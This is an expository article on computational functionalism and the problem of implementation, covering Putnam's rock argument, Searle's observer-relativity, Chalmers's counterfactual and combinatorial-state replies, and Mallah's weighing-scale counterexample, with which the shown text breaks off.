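# Computational functionalism and the differences between brain and computer implementations of a mind

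## What computational functionalism claims and where implementation enters

Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right computation is sufficient for having a given mental state. If it is true, a pain or a belief depends on the pattern of processing in a brain and not on the cells that carry it out, and anything else that ran the same computation would have the same pain or belief. The view grew out of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's work in the 1960s. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, judge that it is now probably the dominant view among computer scientists. The view combines a claim about what mental states are with a claim about computation, and a person can accept the first without the second.

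### Roles and realizers

Functionalism, the broader doctrine, is the view that a state is a pain or a desire because of what it does in the system it belongs to. Many ordinary concepts are also defined by function. Ned Block's *What is functionalism?* (1996) gives the example of a carburettor, which is anything that mixes fuel and air in an internal combustion engine, whatever its material. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately crude sketch of pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, wincing, the belief that something is wrong with the body and the desire for the state to stop.

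That pattern of causes and effects is the *role*. The *realizer* is the physical mechanism that fills the role in a particular creature. Philosophers usually use the firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre, as a placeholder for the human realizer of pain; a Martian might have a different realizer. Functionalists disagree about whether pain is the role or the realizer. Role functionalists identify pain with the property of having some state that fills the role, so the human and the Martian share it. Realizer functionalists identify pain with the realizer, so human pain is C-fibre firing and the Martian has a different state that fills the same role. Computational functionalism belongs with role functionalism, since it holds that performing the same computation is enough for having the same mental state.

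Functionalists were reacting to two older views. Behaviourists equated mental states with dispositions to behave, but no mental state produces any particular behaviour by itself. Someone who expects rain, for example, takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. Identity theorists equated each type of mental state with a type of neural state, which seems to rule out pain in any creature with a brain very different from ours. Functionalists kept the internal states that behaviourists had rejected, but did not define them in terms of neurons.

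### A machine with two states

Computer science supplied an exact model of a state defined entirely by its role. An *automaton* is an abstract machine with a set of states and rules for moving between them. The automaton below tracks whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s. It is based on an example of Block's, with the outputs for 0 changed so that they are always correct.

| | Input 1 | Input 0 |
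|---|---|---|
| **In state S1** | output "Odd", go to S2 | output "Even", stay in S1 |
| **In state S2** | output "Even", go to S1 | output "Odd", stay in S2 |

According to Block, the table fully defines S1, the state the machine starts in. To be in S1 is to have the first of some pair of properties, P and Q, that are related to inputs, outputs and each other as the table specifies. If the machine has P and receives a 1, it outputs "Odd" and moves to Q. If it has P and receives a 0, it outputs "Even" and stays in P. The other two cells specify what it does when it has Q. The definition requires that such a pair exist but doesn't restrict what the properties are.

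One way to build the machine is with an impulse relay, an electrically operated switch. Each pulse of current moves the relay's contact to the other side, where it stays until the next pulse. A lamp marked "Even" lights up when the contact is on the left, and a lamp marked "Odd" lights up when it is on the right. Once a second, an operator either sends a pulse or does not.

Another way is to use water. Two taps are mounted crosswise on one shaft, so one is open exactly when the other is shut. The first feeds a basin marked "Even" and the second feeds a basin marked "Odd". A burst of water from an input pipe strikes a paddle and gives the shaft a quarter turn, and a catch holds it there. If one second passes without a burst, the shaft stays where it was.

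A *mapping* is a rule that assigns states of a computation to states of a physical system. For these two devices the obvious one is:

| Automaton | Relay | Water |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | contact on the left | first tap open |
| S2 | contact on the right | second tap open |
| Input 1 / input 0 | pulse / no pulse | burst / no burst |
| "Even" / "Odd" | left lamp / right lamp | first basin / second basin |

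Under this mapping, both devices follow the table, so both *implement* the automaton. A physical system implements an abstract computation when it performs that computation.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, states the condition in general form. Each cell of the table has the form (S, I) → (S′, O′), where S is the old state, I the input, S′ the new state and O′ the output. A physical system implements the automaton if there is a mapping *f* such that the following holds for every cell. Whenever the system is in a physical state *s* with *f*(*s*) = S and receives an input *i* with *f*(*i*) = I, this reliably causes it to enter a state *s*′ with *f*(*s*′) = S′ and produce an output *o*′ with *f*(*o*′) = O′.

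Because of the words "every" and "reliably", Chalmers's condition also covers states and inputs that never occur. Suppose the relay receives three pulses in a row and then someone smashes it. The two cells for input 0 were never used, but the condition still requires that if a second had passed without a pulse, the contact would have stayed where it was. A statement about what a system would have done in a state or with an input that did not occur is a *counterfactual*.

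Block uses a bucket of water to show why a definition of implementation might need counterfactuals. Someone shouts "one" at the bucket, waits, and shouts "one" again. Afterwards, they pair the arrangement of the water at the first shout with S1, and the heat it gave off or took in at that moment with "Odd". They pair the arrangement and heat at the second shout with S2 and "Even". Under this pairing, the bucket went through the right states and gave the right answers at those two moments. Yet nobody would use it to count anything. There is no reason to think that the water would have done what the pairing requires for a 0 if the first shout had not come. Block concludes that a true realization must also satisfy the counterfactuals in the table.

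### Putnam's proposal

In *Minds and machines*, first published in 1960, Putnam (1975) compared minds with Turing machines, the idealized computers described by Alan Turing that read and write symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules. At first he argued only that the traditional puzzles about mind and body, such as how I know that I am in pain, arise just as well for any machine that can answer questions about its own structure. According to Piccinini's *The Mind as Neural Software?*, Putnam held back in 1960 from calling mental states Turing-machine states because the mind might not be a causally closed system. He had dropped this reservation by 1967.

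Putnam (1975), *The nature of mental states*, contains the 1967 proposal that pain is a functional state of a whole organism. Putnam models the organism as a probabilistic automaton, whose machine table gives the probability of every next state and every motor output for each state and each complete set of sensory inputs. A "Description" of a system is a true statement that it has states related as some such table specifies. An organism that can feel pain must have a Description of a suitable kind, and must not be divisible into parts that each have a Description of that kind. Putnam added the second condition so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single organism that feels pain. An organism that meets both conditions is in pain exactly when some of its sensory inputs fall within a certain subset. Putnam did not say precisely which kind of Description is suitable, but expected it to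 include something like a preference ordering, some capacity to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage to the body.

Putnam supported this with an argument about octopuses. An identity theorist, who equates pain with a physical-chemical state of the brain, must find a state that mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all be in, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Putnam admitted that such a state might exist, because the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, into nearly identical structures, and the same could have happened with pain. But the identity theory requires a shared physical state for every psychological state, so it fails if even one, such as hunger, has different physical correlates in octopuses and mammals. Putnam thought these animals were more likely to share a functional organization, because people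 identify hunger and thirst in other species by behaviour, and similar behaviour is better evidence of similar organization than of similar chemistry.

The thesis that different physical states can realize the same mental state became known as *multiple realizability*, and it persuaded many philosophers. It is weaker than it can look, because Putnam claims only that somewhat different brains can probably fill the same mental role. Octopuses and mammals both have neurons, so extending the thesis to relays and water taps requires a further argument that the octopus example doesn't provide.

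In the 1967 paper, Putnam calls the requirement that a creature in pain be a probabilistic automaton empty, since "everything is a Probabilistic Automaton under some Description." The point did not threaten functionalism then, but two decades later Putnam used a much stronger version of it to attack the theory.

### Functionalism without computation

Because Putnam described mental roles as machine tables, many later writers treated functionalism and the computational theory of mind as a single doctrine. Piccinini distinguishes functionalism, the thesis that the mind is the functional organization of the brain, from computationalism, the thesis that this organization is computational. Computational functionalism combines the two, but neither entails the other. A camshaft's function is to lift an engine's valves, and a mechanic cites that function to explain the engine, but no one supposes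 that the engine is computing. A brain could likewise have a functional organization without computing. Conversely, someone might grant that brains compute and still deny that computing is what makes their states mental.

*Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) distinguishes bare functionalism from two narrower views. Bare functionalists hold only that a mental state's causal relations to stimuli, behaviour and other mental states settle which state it is. They can require particular, concrete inputs and outputs. The philosopher John Searle has long objected that a computer model of an oven cooks no turkey, and a bare functionalist can agree, holding that nothing is in pain unless it tends to produce actual screaming or flinching. Bare functionalists can also hold that some of the causal relations inside a head matter without being computational.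 Computational functionalists give up both options. For them any inputs and outputs will do if the computational relations among them are right, so using lamps or basins makes no difference. Digital computational functionalists add that the computation is digital, which is a further commitment because brains may compute in some analog way. A functionalist can therefore consistently deny that a digital computer could be conscious.

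The Church–Turing thesis does not establish computational functionalism, though it is often used to argue for it. The thesis says that a Turing machine can compute any function that some systematic procedure can compute, which is a claim about mathematical functions and implies nothing about brains. According to Chandaria and colleagues, the argument would need to show that the brain's relevant dynamics are computable in principle, that some buildable machine could simulate them, and that the simulation would preserve whatever organization mental states depend on. The first two are questions for physics and engineering. The philosophical dispute is about the third, which even a perfect simulation would not settle by itself.

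### Felt experience and physical duplicates

Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of mental properties. Psychological properties, such as learning and belief, are characterized by their causal role, while phenomenal properties are characterized by how they feel. *Phenomenal consciousness* is felt experience, as distinct from the ability to process information, report or act. Computational functionalism is fairly easy to accept for psychological properties, because if learning is a certain pattern of causes and effects, then whatever has the pattern learns. Most of the controversy is about phenomenal properties. Chalmers thinks they also go with the pattern, but he gives a separate argument for them because no definition of the feeling of pain in terms of its causal role looks adequate.

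Physicalism does not settle whether a computer running a brain's computation would have the same mind. One kind of fact *supervenes* on another when the first cannot differ unless the second does. For instance, which lamp is lit on the relay box cannot differ unless something in the wiring or the current does. *Physicalism* here means the view that an exact physical duplicate of a thing has all its mental properties, so that mental facts supervene on physical ones. Most functionalists have been physicalists of this sort, though they need not be; Block points out that an immaterial soul could operate an automaton as long as it followed the machine table. A physicalist need not be a functionalist either. Physicalism implies that an atom-for-atom copy of a brain has the same mind, but a computer running the brain's computation is physically very different from the brain. Physicalism therefore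 does not entail *substrate independence*, the claim that a property does not depend on the material in which a process runs.

### Two questions

Computational functionalists therefore need to explain when a physical thing runs a given computation, and whether a brain and a computer that run the same computation must have the same mental properties. Chalmers poses these as separate questions.

Suppose that someone answers the first question perfectly, with a rule that includes the relay box and the water device, excludes the bucket, and clearly classifies every brain and computer. The rule would establish that the two devices both track odd and even. They would still differ in many other ways; for example, only one of them hums. No rule about implementation can determine whether pain is like the tracking, which the devices share, or like the humming, which they don't. *From Maps to Metabolism*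 (2026) makes this point against recent accounts that tie computation closely to the brain's organized mechanisms. It argues that these accounts are a real advance on the picture of the mind as software detached from its hardware, but that they leave phenomenal consciousness unexplained.

Suppose instead that someone proves that systems running the same computation must have the same mind, but the only test for running a computation is whether a system's states can be freely paired with the computation's states, as the bucket's were. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) explains that if anyone may choose the mapping, any physical system maps onto any computation, and whether a thing is conscious depends on who is interpreting it. The proof would then imply that the bucket has the same experiences as the brain.

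## Why functionalism fails if every object runs every program

The bucket of water counted 1s only because someone paired its states with the automaton's states afterwards. If a pairing of that kind is enough for running a computation, computational functionalism has absurd consequences. The argument is short:

1. Running the right computation is sufficient for having a mind.
2. An object runs a computation if some mapping matches the sequence of its physical states to the sequence of the computation's states.
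3. The mapping may group physical states in any way at all.

A rock passes through an enormous number of physical states in an afternoon. If we can group those states however we like, some mapping matches them to the states of a brain's computation during an afternoon of toothache. If such a mapping is all it takes to run a computation, functionalism implies that the rock has a toothache, and by the same reasoning that it has every other mind as well.

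Chalmers (1996) writes in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that anyone who grants that rocks run every automaton must either accept an extreme panpsychism, in which nearly everything has a mind, or deny that computation suffices for a mind. *From Maps to Metabolism* gives a version of the argument called "Dancing with Pixies", in which the things that would be conscious include clouds, rivers and the economy. It adds that a theory of consciousness that cannot distinguish conscious systems from rocks does not explain consciousness at all.

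Functionalists cannot drop the claim that computation suffices, because that claim is their theory. They can drop the account of implementation in the other two premises, but then they owe a better one. The argument therefore supports a conditional: computational functionalism is broken unless running a computation takes more than the existence of a mapping. (A different response is to suppose that every computation exists anyway, whatever rocks do.)

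### Putnam's proof

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Putnam tried to prove that free mappings are too permissive. His theorem is that every ordinary open system realizes every abstract finite automaton. An open system is one that outside influences can reach, such as a rock. The proof begins with automata that have no inputs or outputs and just pass from one state to the next.

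Putnam's theorem relies on an assumption about physics, the Principle of Noncyclical Behavior. Under this principle, an ordinary object is in different *maximal states* at different times, where a maximal state is the object's complete physical condition at a moment. Putnam argues that electromagnetic and gravitational signals from natural clocks reach every such object, so its maximal state always carries some trace of the time. Chalmers points out that signals from several sources might cancel out, so that an object does repeat a state. This would weaken the theorem only slightly, since a proof that every non-repeating object runs every automaton would still be alarming.

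Putnam's example is an automaton with two states, A and B, that alternate for ever. If it starts in A and takes one step a minute, it runs through ABABABA between 12:00 and 12:07. To find the same run in a rock:

1. Divide the seven minutes into seven intervals of one minute.
2. Let s₁ be the set of all the maximal states that the rock is in from 12:00 up to, but not including, 12:01. Let s₂ be the set for the next minute, and so on up to s₇. Because the rock never repeats a maximal state, no state belongs to two sets.
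3. Define a physical state *a* as being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and a physical state *b* as being in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
4. Map *a* to A and *b* to B.

| Interval starting at | Set of maximal states | Physical state | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s₁ | *a* | A |
| 12:01 | s₂ | *b* | B |
| 12:02 | s₃ | *a* | A |
| 12:03 | s₄ | *b* | B |
| 12:04 | s₅ | *a* | A |
| 12:05 | s₆ | *b* | B |
| 12:06 | s₇ | *a* | A |

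Putnam also wanted being in *a* to cause the change to *b*, since a sequence of states alone is not a computation. He therefore further assumed that physical quantities change continuously. He argued that a mathematically omniscient being who knew that the rock was in *a* at some moment, and knew the conditions at its boundary at that moment, could work out the rock's exact state. The being could then use the laws of nature and the later boundary conditions to work out everything the rock did next. Chalmers replies that this does not guarantee the counterfactuals that implementation requires, although any object that contains a clock and a dial can satisfy even those counterfactuals for automata without inputs.

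The obvious objection is that *a* and *b* are not real states of the rock, just lists of unrelated conditions joined by "or". Chalmers does not rely on this objection, because it requires a line between natural and unnatural states. That line must be objective if having a mind is to be an objective matter, and there seems to be no such line. The states also keep the same identity throughout the day, and the objection that they don't misreads the proof. Putnam uses the clock to pick out which conditions belong to *a*, but *a* is then a fixed set of conditions, and the rock would be in *a* whenever it met any of them.

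The method works for any automaton of this kind. For the run ABCABCA, the mapping groups s₁, s₄ and s₇ as A, s₂ and s₅ as B, and s₃ and s₆ as C. For a brain's computation, we divide the seven minutes into as many intervals as the computation has steps. In each case, whoever builds the mapping has to know the automaton's run beforehand. The rock contributes only a sequence of distinct states, and everything else comes from the mapping. This is a good reason to doubt that the rock is computing, but functionalists can use it only if their account of implementation rules out such mappings.

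### Inputs, outputs and the return of behaviourism

Brains receive signals from eyes and ears and send signals to muscles, so a realistic automaton for a brain has inputs and outputs. If these are also abstract, so that any physical event may count as an input, Putnam's method extends to them. Functionalists can block this extension and exclude rocks by requiring specific physical inputs and outputs that rocks lack, such as light on a retina and the movement of a hand.

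Putnam's second result is about objects that have the same inputs and outputs as an automaton. Suppose an object receives the string 111111 at 12:00 and prints 11 at 12:07, and some automaton would have done the same. In between, the object passes through states that never repeat, and the method of the first proof maps them to whatever states the automaton would have passed through. The object therefore realizes the automaton merely by producing the right output.

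Two different programs can divide by three when numbers are written as rows of 1s. One crosses off the 1s in groups of three and prints a single 1 for each group. The other counts the 1s and looks up the answer in a stored table. If physical states can be mapped freely to program states, any object that turns 111111 into 11 in those seven minutes runs both programs, whatever is inside it.

If every object runs every program, functionalism loses an important advantage over behaviourism. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, explains that behaviourism fails because two beings could respond to everything in the same way and still differ mentally. Computational functionalists can account for this difference, since the two beings may run different algorithms between input and output. But if every object with the right inputs and outputs runs all the algorithms that could connect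 them, the two beings run the same algorithms, and functionalists can't explain the mental difference this way. Putnam concludes that functionalism "would imply behaviorism", meaning that having a mental state would amount to having certain dispositions to behave.

Putnam's conclusion is, if anything, too mild. Behaviourists cared about what a creature would do in circumstances that never arise, while Putnam's construction covers only one run. For example, a box that subtracts four turns 111111 (six in unary) into 11 (two), and so does a box that divides by three. If any mapping from physical states to program states is allowed, the subtracting box was also dividing by three from 12:00 to 12:07.

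### More than one computation in the same brain

If every object runs every computation, functionalism implies that rocks have minds. It also implies that each person has every possible mind at once, because a person's brain would run every computation too.

Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, trace this problem to statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that relates the large-scale properties of matter to the motions of its particles. A system's *microstate* is its precise physical state. A *macrostate* is a set of microstates that share some aspect, such as the same volume or the same distribution of energy. Because a physical system's possible states form a continuum, they can be divided into macrostates in infinitely many ways. Each division gives a true but partial description of the system's microstate.

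On the simple account of implementation that Hemmo and Shenker adopt from Putnam, a computation consists of a physical process plus a choice of which macrostates to call "1" and which to call "0". Take a system that passes through eight states, S₀ to S₇. If we call every other state "1", starting with S₀, the system produces 10101010. If we call the first four "1" and the rest "0", the same process produces 11110000. Physicists don't need to choose between these descriptions, just as they don't need to choose between a gas's volume and its energy. But computational functionalism holds that a computation of the right kind comes with a mind, so each description that fits may come with a separate mind.

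A more modest result than Putnam's is that some systems complex enough to compute run more than one computation at once. Hemmo and Shenker call this the multiple-computations theorem and regard it as uncontroversial even under stricter accounts of implementation. Shagrir gives an example that needs no contrived groupings. It uses two kinds of electronic gate, P and S, each with two inputs and one output. Every voltage is low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) or high (above 5).

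| Inputs | Output of P | Output of S |
|---|---|---|
| both high | high | high |
| both middle, or one middle and one high | middle | middle |
| one low, the other middle or high | middle | low |
| both low | low | low |

If only high voltages count as 1, both gates output 1 exactly when both inputs are 1, so both compute AND. If middle voltages also count as 1, S still computes AND, but P outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. A chain of gates in the order S, P, S, P therefore performs AND, AND, AND, AND on the first reading and AND, OR, AND, OR on the second. Both readings apply a single rule to the whole chain and hold for every possible input, so requiring a reading to support counterfactuals does not exclude either.

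Shagrir argues that someone could build a very large machine from such gates that ran both a mind's computation and another computation of equal complexity. He has no proof of this, partly because nobody knows which computations suffice for a mind. Chalmers is willing to accept that one piece of matter might have two minds. Shagrir finds this harder to accept, since the additional mind would be deluded about the world and would have no effects of its own. Still, two minds in a specially designed machine are a much smaller problem for functionalism than a mind in every rock, so the modest theorem challenges functionalism without making it trivial.

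Hemmo and Shenker argue that a brain's surroundings cannot select one of its computations as the real one. A laptop's screen does affect its user through only some of the laptop's physical properties, but the surroundings are physical too and have many macrostates of their own. One aspect of the environment may interact electromagnetically with one aspect of the system, while a second aspect interacts gravitationally with another. Preferring one pairing requires preferring one aspect of the environment, and using a further environment to justify that preference starts a regress. We could end the regress by declaring that muscles and behaviour determine which computation is real, but this is the behaviourism that Putnam warned about.

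Hemmo and Shenker's own solution is the identity theory, on which an experience is identical to one macroscopic property of the brain, and no environment has to select that property. Functionalists cannot adopt this solution, because if they name a specific physical property, anything that lacks it also lacks the experience, whatever it computes. But Hemmo and Shenker reach their dilemma by treating all divisions into macrostates as equally good. Functionalists can agree that all of these divisions exist and still hold that only some, perhaps those that support reliable transitions, matter for having a mind. Shagrir's gates suggest that such a restriction may leave more than one computation, but not that it would leave all of them.

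### Whether computation needs someone to assign the symbols

Putnam's argument concerns how many computations an object runs. Searle argues instead that no object runs any computation by itself. The best-known remark in his *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) is that the wall behind him was running the Wordstar word processor, because some pattern of molecule movements in it has the same structure as the program. This claim is weaker than Putnam's theorem, because Searle claims only that for any program there is some sufficiently complex object that runs it under some description. A large enough wall would therefore run whatever program a brain runs.

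Searle traces the problem of the wall to the nature of syntax, the arrangement of symbols. Functionalists compare computers with carburettors, but a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect, which limits what it can be made of. A computer needs only something to which we can assign 0s and 1s, so computer scientists say that even trained pigeons could make up a computer. Searle concludes that syntax is not a physical feature like mass, but exists relative to an observer who treats physical states as symbols. On this view, a pattern in the brain that happens to match a program is a computation only for someone who interprets it that way, just as a naturally chair-shaped rock functions as a chair only for someone who uses it as one.

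Searle thinks a stricter definition of computation could probably ensure that walls don't count as running Wordstar, but that computation would still be relative to an observer. He was more guarded in The New York Review of Books, where he allowed that someone might still give a clear meaning to the question of whether brains are intrinsically digital computers.

*From Maps to Metabolism* supports Searle with a simpler gate than Shagrir's. The gate outputs 5 volts when both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. It computes AND if 5 volts means "true", and OR if 0 volts does. The example is correct, but it should not worry a functionalist, because functionalists define states by their relations, not their names, and the two readings are the same pattern with the names exchanged. A proof that the relations themselves depend on an observer would be a problem for functionalism, but Searle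 does not supply one.

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, tries to close this gap. (Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, but says the findings do not reflect his employer's views, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026).) He argues that the abstract states in a mapping are concepts. Concepts exist only in a creature that has had experiences and extracted what they have in common, as people form the concept of red from many encounters with red things. The mapping is an association in the mind of such a creature, which he calls the mapmaker.

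A transistor may settle at a stable 5 volts without anyone's help, which Lerchner calls discretization. He uses the term alphabetization for treating that voltage, along with a range of slightly different ones, as a single symbol from a fixed alphabet, and says that hardware can never do this without a mapmaker. A device that steps through one fixed sequence of voltages could be playing a melody, playing it backwards or listing share prices, depending on which key someone uses to interpret the voltages.

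Lerchner concludes that functionalists have the order wrong. They think that physics produces computation, which produces consciousness. He puts physics first, followed by consciousness, concepts and then computation. In his view, computation cannot explain consciousness because it already requires it, and greater scale or complexity would not change this. He allows that a machine might still be conscious, but this would be because of its physical constitution, not its program.

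This argument would be more damaging than Putnam's if it worked, because restricting which mappings count wouldn't refute it. But it assumes that abstract states are concepts with meanings, and the states of an automaton don't need meanings. The contact in the relay box stands in the relations that define S1 whether or not anyone has the concept of an odd number. A mapping doesn't have to be in anybody's mind either. It is a mathematical relation that can hold unnoticed, just as two mountains can be ten miles apart before anyone measures the distance.

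*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* similarly replies that convention determines which voltage counts as "1", but not whether that voltage switches the next transistor. Lerchner holds that singling out a range of voltages as a state already alphabetizes it. The reply is that a choice of variables, unlike a label, can be wrong about a device, because it may predict that changing one part will affect another when it doesn't. The melody example changes only the labels.

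*From Maps to Metabolism* defends Lerchner on this point. It argues that if two different devices run the same computation, they must share an abstract type, and someone still has to decide which devices belong to it. But that seems true of every general term. Someone had to form the concept of a heart, but hearts pumped blood long before that, so classifying things does not make them depend on people.

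### Why a working science can do without the theory

Searle complained in 1990 that researchers did not agree on what a symbol was, or on when two systems run the same program. Cognitive scientists have worked without such agreement. David Marr, for example, described vision as computing a three-dimensional description of the world from the two-dimensional array on the retina, and researchers test proposals of this kind against evidence such as reaction times. If they can do this without a theory of implementation, functionalists may not need one either.

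*A Theory of Computational Implementation* (Rescorla, 2016) explains how psychology uses computational models. A model is a hypothesis, and a system implements the model if the model accurately describes it. Rescorla's example is an elevator controller with four states, each a combination of first or second floor with door open or closed. To implement this model, a system must have a door, be able to travel between two floors, and respond to its buttons as the model specifies, so a rock does not implement it. Rescorla does not try to define implementation in more basic terms, and notes that philosophers have not defined causation or knowledge that way either.

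Putnam's proof does not apply to the elevator because the elevator's model specifies what its states are. Rescorla observes that triviality arguments work only if implementation requires no more than a match of structure, perhaps with limits on inputs and outputs. Scientists usually require more, because they have independent ways to identify what they are modelling, such as an image on the retina or a judgement of distance. Computational functionalists cannot use this defence. They say that any states with the right pattern will do, so that silicon or water can replace neurons, and the argument from free mappings applies to that claim.

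Psychologists and functionalists also have different tasks. A psychologist studies people, who have minds on any theory, and asks which model predicts what they do. A functionalist says what having a mind consists in, which has consequences for every object in the universe, including those that nobody will ever model. A psychologist can use two models if both fit, but if two computations fit the same brain, a functionalist has to say whether there are two minds. Success in the laboratory therefore cannot settle what having a mind consists in. According to *From Maps to Metabolism*, such success shows that computational models are good tools for understanding a mechanism, not that the computation makes the mechanism conscious. Searle similarly points out that a word processor simulates a typewriter very well, but nobody infers that typewriters work by running word processors.

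Researchers in unconventional computation, who try to compute with physical systems other than ordinary chips, have a practical need for an account of implementation when they don't know which of a system's states to look at. *A Perspective on Putnam’s Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional Computation* (2015) treats Putnam's theorem as a challenge to the whole field and looks for an algorithm that would identify the automaton a given system naturally implements. Functionalists face much the same problem when they ask whether an unfamiliar object has a mind.

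Rescorla's point about definitions weakens the conditional in one respect. A relation can be real although nobody can define it, so functionalism could be true even if no one ever defined implementation. But functionalism fails if the relation holds between every object and every computation. It would also be circular if the relation depended on users or interpreters, since their minds are among the things it is supposed to explain. Putnam's proof shows that free mappings relate every object to every computation, so they cannot be what makes anything a mind. The proof does not cover mappings that must satisfy further conditions. A functionalist needs conditions that exclude the rock, admit a brain made of something other than neurons, and do not depend on what anyone uses the object for.

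## Rules for which mappings count as implementations

Putnam built the rock's mapping after the fact, from a single run. The obvious fix is to require that a mapping also correctly describe what the object would have done under other conditions. This rule excludes the rock but still allows other objects that plainly aren't computing, so philosophers have added further rules to exclude them.

### What would have happened otherwise

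Chalmers finds two faults in Putnam's argument about the rock. The first concerns the transitions the rock actually went through. A rock is affected by its surroundings, so if a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that belongs to neither *a* nor *b*. Putnam's omniscient being could predict the rock's next state only by knowing what the surroundings would do throughout the next minute. Chalmers doesn't allow the prediction to depend on that knowledge, because the rock's state in one minute should itself bring about its state in the next.

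The other fault is that Putnam's mapping ignores transitions that never happened. Suppose the automaton also has the rules C → D and D → C, which a run of As and Bs never uses. Putnam's mapping assigns no physical states to C or D. The rock satisfies "if C, then D" only in the weak sense that it is never in C, but Chalmers's condition also covers unused rules. Putnam matched only a *trace* of the automaton, the list of states from one run, and many different automata can share a trace.

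Putnam replied to objections of this kind that counterfactuals depend on how similar other possible worlds are to ours, and that similarity between worlds is even vaguer than the notion of implementation. Chalmers answers that his counterfactuals require only that a system in state *a* goes to state *b* however it got into *a*, which involves no comparison between worlds. This requirement is like the law of gravity, which holds under all circumstances and not just between 12:00 and 12:07.

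This requirement excludes the rock, the bucket, and the box that subtracts four, which Putnam's method counted as dividing by three. Given nine 1s, that box would print five 1s, while a box that divides by three would print three.

### A clock, a dial and a strip of paper

Chalmers then shows that some very simple objects have correct counterfactuals too. Take an object with two parts. A *clock* is a part that passes through a sequence of different states whatever happens around it. A *dial* is a part that someone can set to any of many positions and that stays where it is. Marks on a rock could serve as a dial, and patterns of radioactive decay might serve as a clock. For the automaton with the rules A → B, B → A, C → D and D → C, the mapping is:

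| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dial at 1** | A | B | A | B |
| **Dial at 2** | C | D | C | D |

With the dial at 1, the object runs through ABAB, but it would have run through CDCD if the dial had been at 2. All four rules hold, including the two that the actual run never uses, and they hold reliably because the clock's surroundings don't affect it. The method works for every automaton without inputs, given enough dial positions and a clock that never stops.

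Chalmers attributes the problem to the use of automata without inputs. Such an automaton is little more than a list of states that ends in a loop, and a clock could go through any such list. A person would have thought and acted differently if events had gone differently, so a plausible automaton for a mind needs inputs. A clock cannot handle inputs, because it advances in the same way whatever they are.

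A strip of paper can satisfy the counterfactuals if it records every input. Chalmers uses the term *input memory* for a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. Leaving outputs aside for now, one example is an automaton that tracks whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s. We can map every strip with an even number of 1s to S1 and every strip with an odd number to S2. Whatever is on the strip and whatever input comes next, the resulting strip maps to the correct state. All the counterfactuals therefore hold, even though the paper only records the inputs and the mapping does the counting.

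Outputs limit this method, because the object has to give the right output for every possible sequence of inputs. But any object that does so and has an input memory and a dial implements every automaton that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Chalmers's example is a machine that prints 0 whatever number it receives. Another automaton exhaustively tests whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. If the simple machine is given a dial and a paper strip as its input memory, it also implements the prime tester.

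For a functionalist, this is nearly as bad as Putnam's second result. Two people who would behave alike in all circumstances would run all the same automata if each carried a video camera and a dial. Functionalists could hardly explain a mental difference between them by saying that one had no camera.

### Separate parts

Chalmers's own solution is the *combinatorial-state automaton*, whose state is made up of several substates, written [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], much as the state of a Turing machine's tape is made up of the symbols in its squares. Its rules specify how each new substate depends on the old substates and the inputs. A physical system implements the automaton only if each substate has its own region of the system and the rules hold for every combination of substates, including those that never occur.

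Paper strips do badly by this standard. Suppose there are three substates and each region has its own strip. When input I arrives, the strips *a*, *b* and *c* become *a*I, *b*I and *c*I. In most automata of interest, the new first substate depends on all three old ones, but the strip *a*I depends only on *a* and the input. Replacing *b* with a different strip should change the first substate, but the first strip would stay the same.

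The method works only if every strip copies all the others, so that [*a*, *b*, *c*] becomes [*abc*I, *abc*I, *abc*I]. Each strip then roughly triples in length at every step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long. An automaton for a brain would have far more than three substates, and Chalmers estimates that the strips would outgrow the universe within a fraction of a second. He concludes that no physically possible object runs a complicated combinatorial-state automaton by accident. He would still like to exclude the giant strips, perhaps by requiring one uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the exact rule for others to find.

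This defence depends on the requirement of separate regions. Without it, we could define the first substate as one grouping of the whole object's states and the second as another grouping of the same states, and the parts would exist only in the mapping. But the requirement may be too strict. An ordinary computer with virtual memory moves the contents of a memory location as space becomes free, so the corresponding substate has no fixed region, yet nobody doubts that the computer is computing.

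### Seventeen is prime, according to an empty scale

In *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, the medical physicist Mallah argues that requiring separate regions doesn't rule out false implementations either, and that the exceptions need not be astronomically large. He uses a weighing scale as a counterexample.

Eight weights of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 grams can represent an eight-digit binary number on a scale, with each weight standing for one digit. Because each weighs twice as much as the one before, all 256 combinations have different totals, and the pointer shows exactly which weights are on the pan. For six of the weights, presence means 1 and absence means 0. For the 1-gram and 16-gram weights, the convention is the opposite, so the empty pan represents 00010001, which is seventeen. The mapping then labels each pointer position "prime" or "not prime",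 whichever is true of the number it represents.

| Weights on the pan | Pointer | Number | Pointer maps to |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 g | 17 | prime |
| 1 g | 1 g | 16 | not prime |
| 2 g | 2 g | 19 | prime |
| 1 g and 2 g | 3 g | 18 | not prime |
| 4 g | 4 g | 21 | not prime |
| 2 g and 4 g | 6 g | 23 | prime |

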